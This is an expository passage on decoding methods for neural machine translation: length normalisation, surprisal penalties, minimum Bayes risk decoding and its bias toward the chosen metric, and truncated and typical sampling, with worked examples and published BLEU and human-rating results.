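The simplest rules adjust the score by the number of tokens in the output, $|y|$. Length normalisation divides the log-likelihood by this number, and a word reward adds a fixed amount $r$ for each token:

$$S_{\text{norm}}(y) = \frac{\log P(y \mid x)}{|y|} \qquad\qquad S_{\text{reward}}(y) = \log P(y \mid x) + r\,|y|$$

Suppose a complete translation has ten tokens, including the end-of-sequence token, each with a probability of 0.7. A short output has three tokens with a probability of 0.7 each, followed by an end-of-sequence token with a probability of 0.15. A copy of the source has a first token with a probability of 0.04 and nine more with a probability of 0.98 each.

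| Candidate | Log-likelihood | Divided by length | With a reward of 0.2 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short output | −2.97 | −0.74 | −2.17 |
| Complete translation | −3.57 | −0.36 | −1.57 |
| Copy of the source | −3.40 | −0.34 | −1.40 |

Likelihood alone ranks the short output first. Both corrections put the complete translation ahead of it, but the copy ranks first because it is as long as the translation and slightly more probable. Yoshida and colleagues point out that a copy can rank first even when copying is extremely rare. If a copy has a probability of one in a billion and the tokens of a good translation have a geometric mean probability of 0.7, the copy is more probable than any such translation of more than 58 tokens.

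The size of the reward also matters. In the example, the short output still beats the complete translation if $r$ is below 0.1. If $r$ is above 0.36, every further token with a probability of 0.7 raises the score, so the search favors longer outputs. In a repetition loop where each token has a probability of 0.98, any reward above about 0.02 makes the score rise with each token. Some systems therefore stop adding the reward once the output reaches a predicted length.

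Yang and colleagues compared these rules on Chinese–English test sentences. Ordinary beam search with a width of 5 scored 32.9 BLEU. Length normalisation scored 34.1 and 34.3 at widths of about 15 and 40, but the translations were only 88% to 89% as long as the references. A reward that stopped at the predicted length raised the length ratio to 97% and BLEU to 35.8 and 36.1. Part of the shortfall under normalisation came from ending the search too soon. A partial output's average score can improve as it grows, so the first outputs to finish may not have the best scores. When the search continued until no partial output could beat the best finished one, BLEU with normalisation rose to 35.0 and 35.1.

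Exact search is the most informative test. In Stahlberg and Byrne's experiment, length normalisation raised its score by about 9 BLEU points. The correction added only a count of tokens, so the model's probabilities must already have ranked translations fairly well apart from their bias towards short ones. Stahlberg and Byrne still regard such corrections as makeshift, because they have no basis in probability theory and often work only at the beam width they were tuned for.

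### Penalising improbable tokens

The short output and the copy have something else in common: each depends on one improbable token. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, tested scores that penalise such tokens. They call $u_t = -\log P(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x)$ the surprisal of token $t$, and one of their penalties adds up the squares:

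$$S(y) = \log P(y \mid x) - \lambda \sum_{t} u_t^2$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the complete translation in the example scores −4.20, the short output −4.96 and the copy −8.58. The right candidate now ranks first, even though the rule doesn't use any information about length or copying.

Meister and colleagues took the idea from psycholinguistics, where the uniform information density hypothesis holds that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence. In "the family that you cook for", the optional "that" signals a new clause. Without it, the word "you" would have to signal the clause and also add its own meaning.

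They also found a penalty that reproduces the usual search methods. It compares each token's surprisal with the lowest surprisal available at that step:

$$R(y) = \sum_{t} \Bigl( u_t - \min_{y'} u_t(y') \Bigr)^2$$

As the weight on this penalty grows without limit, the highest-scoring output becomes the one that greedy decoding returns. A version of the objective that scores sets of $k$ outputs gives the result of beam search with width $k$.

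A narrow beam may therefore have acted as an unintended penalty on improbable tokens. It usually drops improbable beginnings, such as the copy's first token, that a wide beam keeps. This would explain why search errors protect quality, since many of them drop an improbable token that would have led to a more probable output overall.

The equivalence is weak evidence, because the penalty measures departures from the choices that greedy decoding or beam search would make anyway. Stronger evidence comes from the experiments, in which Meister and colleagues translated 1,000 English–French news sentences at several beam widths. The last row gives the range of BLEU scores for the squared penalty, the greedy penalty and a combination of penalties.

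| Score | Width 5 | Width 10 | Width 100 | Width 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood alone | 36.42 | 36.30 | 32.83 | 14.66 |
| Divided by length | 36.02 | 35.94 | 35.80 | 35.11 |
| With penalties | 36.45–36.92 | 36.42–36.65 | 36.13–36.48 | 35.96–36.35 |

At a width of 500, the penalties recovered more than 21 of the 21.8 BLEU points that plain search had lost. Exact search with a strong enough greedy penalty also came close to the BLEU score of the best beam search. This is partly expected, because a very strong greedy penalty turns exact search into greedy decoding, which translates reasonably well. The squared penalty does not turn search into greedy decoding, so its success at wide beams is better evidence that many of the bad outputs can be identified from the model's own token probabilities.

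It is doubtful that evenness is the reason. Two other penalties measured it most directly, by the variance of surprisal and by the difference in surprisal between neighbouring tokens, and they performed worst. Meister and colleagues suggest this is because these two do not also penalise high surprisal. BLEU fell as surprisal became more uneven, but the researchers weakened the same penalty to produce both changes, so the correlation does not show that unevenness lowers quality.

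The squared penalty barely affects repetition loops, because their tokens are nearly certain, and it penalizes unusual words that a good translation may need. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) give a German sentence that one translator rendered as "The outbreak occurred 'predictably'", which had a log-likelihood of −18.1. Beam search returned the literal and wrong "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which had a log-likelihood of −2.8.

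### Choosing the output most similar to the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding drops likelihood as the score altogether. In its current form it works as follows:

1. The model generates $n$ outputs by sampling.
2. A similarity metric compares every output with every other.
3. The program averages each output's similarity to the rest.
4. It returns the output with the highest average.

The average estimates an output's expected utility, with the samples standing in for the unknown human translation. Probability enters only through how often the model produces an output, since one that appears twice counts twice. Suppose the samples are "The committee postponed the meeting until Monday" (A), "The committee put the meeting off until Monday" (B) and "The meeting was postponed" (C), with these invented similarities:

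| | A | B | C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.8 | – | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.3 | – | 0.40 |

The rule returns A, even if C is the shortest and therefore has the highest likelihood. An empty output would have a similarity of about zero to all three.

The same reasoning applies to copies. *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* (Müller and Sennrich, 2021) tested this by adding copied sentences to the training data. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, around half of the outputs from a beam of 5 were copies, compared with fewer than 10% with MBR. The quality of MBR's outputs also rose steadily as the number of samples grew from 5 to 100. MBR chose outputs using chrF, a metric that counts shared sequences of characters, so it added no knowledge from human ratings. This is good evidence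 that a contaminated model's probabilities can still be used to choose good outputs. However, on clean data from the same source as the training set, MBR approached beam search's scores but did not exceed them.

Eikema and Aziz got mixed results from MBR with 30 samples per sentence. Over six translation directions, it averaged 28.8 on METEOR and beam search averaged 28.6, although MBR had an advantage because it also used METEOR as its similarity metric. It scored higher than beam search from English into Nepali (34.9 against 31.3) and lower from English into German (31.5 against 34.9). Choosing the sample that scored highest against the human translation would have averaged 32.0, so the samples included better translations than the ones MBR chose.

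Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark the errors in English–German output. A minor error counts as 1 point and a major error as 5, so lower scores are better. MBR chose among 1,000 samples per sentence, using four metrics. These included YiSi, which compares words by meaning, and BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings.

| Method | Error score | Average log-likelihood | BLEU |
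|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, width 4 | 2.03 | −11.5 | 34.3 |
| MBR with BLEU | 1.86 | −11.2 | 34.7 |
| MBR with chrF | 2.14 | −13.2 | 34.2 |
| MBR with YiSi | 2.45 | −11.4 | 34.2 |
| MBR with BLEURT | 1.66 | −24.4 | 25.4 |
| Human translation | 0.39 | −38.0 | 31.5 |

Selecting translations with BLEURT gave clearly better results than beam search, although the selected translations were about 400,000 times less probable, judging by the difference in average log-likelihood. Their BLEU score was 9 points lower, which suggests that wording shared with reference translations is a poor measure of these methods. For German–English, the error score improved from 0.35 to 0.27, but the difference was not statistically significant.

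With the three metrics that had not learned from human ratings, MBR scored both above and below beam search. The model's probabilities were thus enough for MBR to roughly match a narrow beam, and most of the gain beyond that probably came from what BLEURT had learned about quality from human ratings. But a learned measure of quality was not enough without comparisons between samples. Freitag and colleagues also chose among the same samples using two metrics that score a translation against the source alone. On a scale of 0 to 6, translators rated these choices 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search and 4.67 for MBR with BLEURT. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source sentence, which comparison with the other samples would have exposed.

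A better selection rule does not make up for a model's poor probabilities. With a network about a quarter of the size, MBR with BLEURT lowered the rating from 4.31 to 3.55.

### Over-optimising the comparison metric

MBR maximises a score, so it can favour outputs that the score wrongly rates highly. Müller and Sennrich found a simple example in German–French translation, where the references averaged 20.2 tokens. Outputs averaged 18.0 tokens when MBR used a version of chrF that rewards precision, and 20.9 when it used one that rewards completeness. Changing the metric changed the bias towards short outputs, but MBR still relied on a proxy.

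Neural metrics have subtler faults. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, drew 128 translations per sentence from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and chose among them using MetricX, a neural metric on which lower scores are better. The chosen translations averaged 0.66 on MetricX, compared with 1.58 for greedy decoding. They also scored better on another neural metric, XCOMET-XXL, with 85.5 against 82.3 for greedy decoding.

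But when human raters marked errors in 400 sentences for each of six language pairs, selection by a single metric did not generally beat greedy decoding. For Chinese–English, translations chosen by MetricX were significantly worse, and in instruction manuals the error score rose from 1.70 to 2.60. In one example, a seller says that an order has not gone out yet but can ship in the afternoon. Selection by either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL favored a fluent translation that said the item was out of stock.

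These results conflict with the 2021 ratings. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that greedy output has become so fluent that selection can improve its fluency little, while selecting by one metric still reduces accuracy. MetricX compares a candidate only with other samples, without using the source, so it can favour a mistake that many samples share.

To combine metrics, the program ranked the 128 translations by each metric and chose the one with the best average rank. The best combination made significantly fewer errors than greedy decoding overall and came first in five of the six language pairs. In the seller example, two other metrics gave the wrong translation low scores, and the combinations that averaged ranks avoided it. Only one person rated each translation, so the smaller differences between systems are uncertain.

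Combining metrics works when they make different mistakes, but neural metrics often learn from similar data. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) studied this overlap with a 7-billion-parameter translation model and 20 candidates per sentence. For English–Chinese, MBR with COMET raised COMET from 87.2 to 88.4 and lowered BLEU from 44.5 to 40.2. COMET and chrF still moved in the same direction for about 63% of sentences, so a minority caused the disagreement. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, though less strongly, so checking one neural metric with another can hide the problem. Pombal and colleagues found a similar distortion when they compared COMET with human ratings from a 2024 translation competition.

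In the latest work, *Overfitting Mitigation via Singular Value Decomposition in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Soetedjo, Sakai and colleagues (2026) try to remove noise from the pairwise scores before choosing a translation. They put the scores in a table, keep only its one to three strongest patterns, and choose from the simplified table. This should work if real agreement between translations forms a few broad patterns, while a metric's quirks appear as scattered noise. With BLEURT as the metric and only the strongest pattern kept, the BLEURT score fell from 61.1 to 60.1 and BLEU rose from 21.8 to 22.3. With BLEU as the metric, the method did not help. The gains are small, come from a model with 418 million parameters and rest on automatic scores, which the experiments on metric bias give reason to distrust.

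None of these experiments shows the full curve of over-optimisation, which would require human ratings at several pool sizes. Soetedjo and colleagues increased the number of comparison texts from 4 to 256, and scores on the other metrics improved along with the target. But the pool of candidates stayed at 256, so the extra texts made each candidate's average score more reliable without giving the rule more candidates to choose from.

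### Sampling without a maximum

Other rules draw each token at random from a restricted list instead of maximising probability. Top-$k$ sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, top-$p$ sampling keeps the most probable tokens until their combined probability reaches $p$, and epsilon sampling drops every token below a fixed probability.

These rules address the small errors that accumulate in plain sampling, as in the example of the misspelled stories. Unlike search, plain sampling rarely returns an empty translation. Cutting the chance of a mistake from 1% to 0.1% per token lowers the share of 100-token texts with at least one mistake from 63% to 10%, though the rules also exclude some good but unusual words.

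Truncation can also exclude some of the bad outputs that a search would choose. A cutoff of 0.02 removes an end-of-sequence token with a probability of 0.001 at the first step, so the empty output becomes impossible. The cutoff keeps the copy's first token, which has a probability of 0.04, but only about 4% of sampled outputs then start with it. Meister and colleagues note that top-$k$ and top-$p$ sampling exclude high-surprisal tokens much as their penalties do.

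Typical sampling departs further from maximisation. It keeps the tokens whose surprisal is closest to the average for that step, until they cover a set share of the probability. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.4 and sixty others have 0.01 each. The average surprisal is 3.13. The most probable token has a surprisal of 0.92 and the others have 4.61, so the others are closer to the average. If the rule keeps half of the probability, it keeps fifty of the rare tokens and drops the most probable one. This can prevent dull or repetitive text, but the rule also selects the rare tokens when they are mistakes.

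Some later experiments with MBR decoding also use truncation. Freitag et al., like Eikema and Aziz, sampled from the model's full distribution, while Pombal et al. and Soetedjo et al. first removed tokens with a probability below 0.02. The later experiments therefore test MBR on a truncated distribution that already excludes many of the improbable errors.
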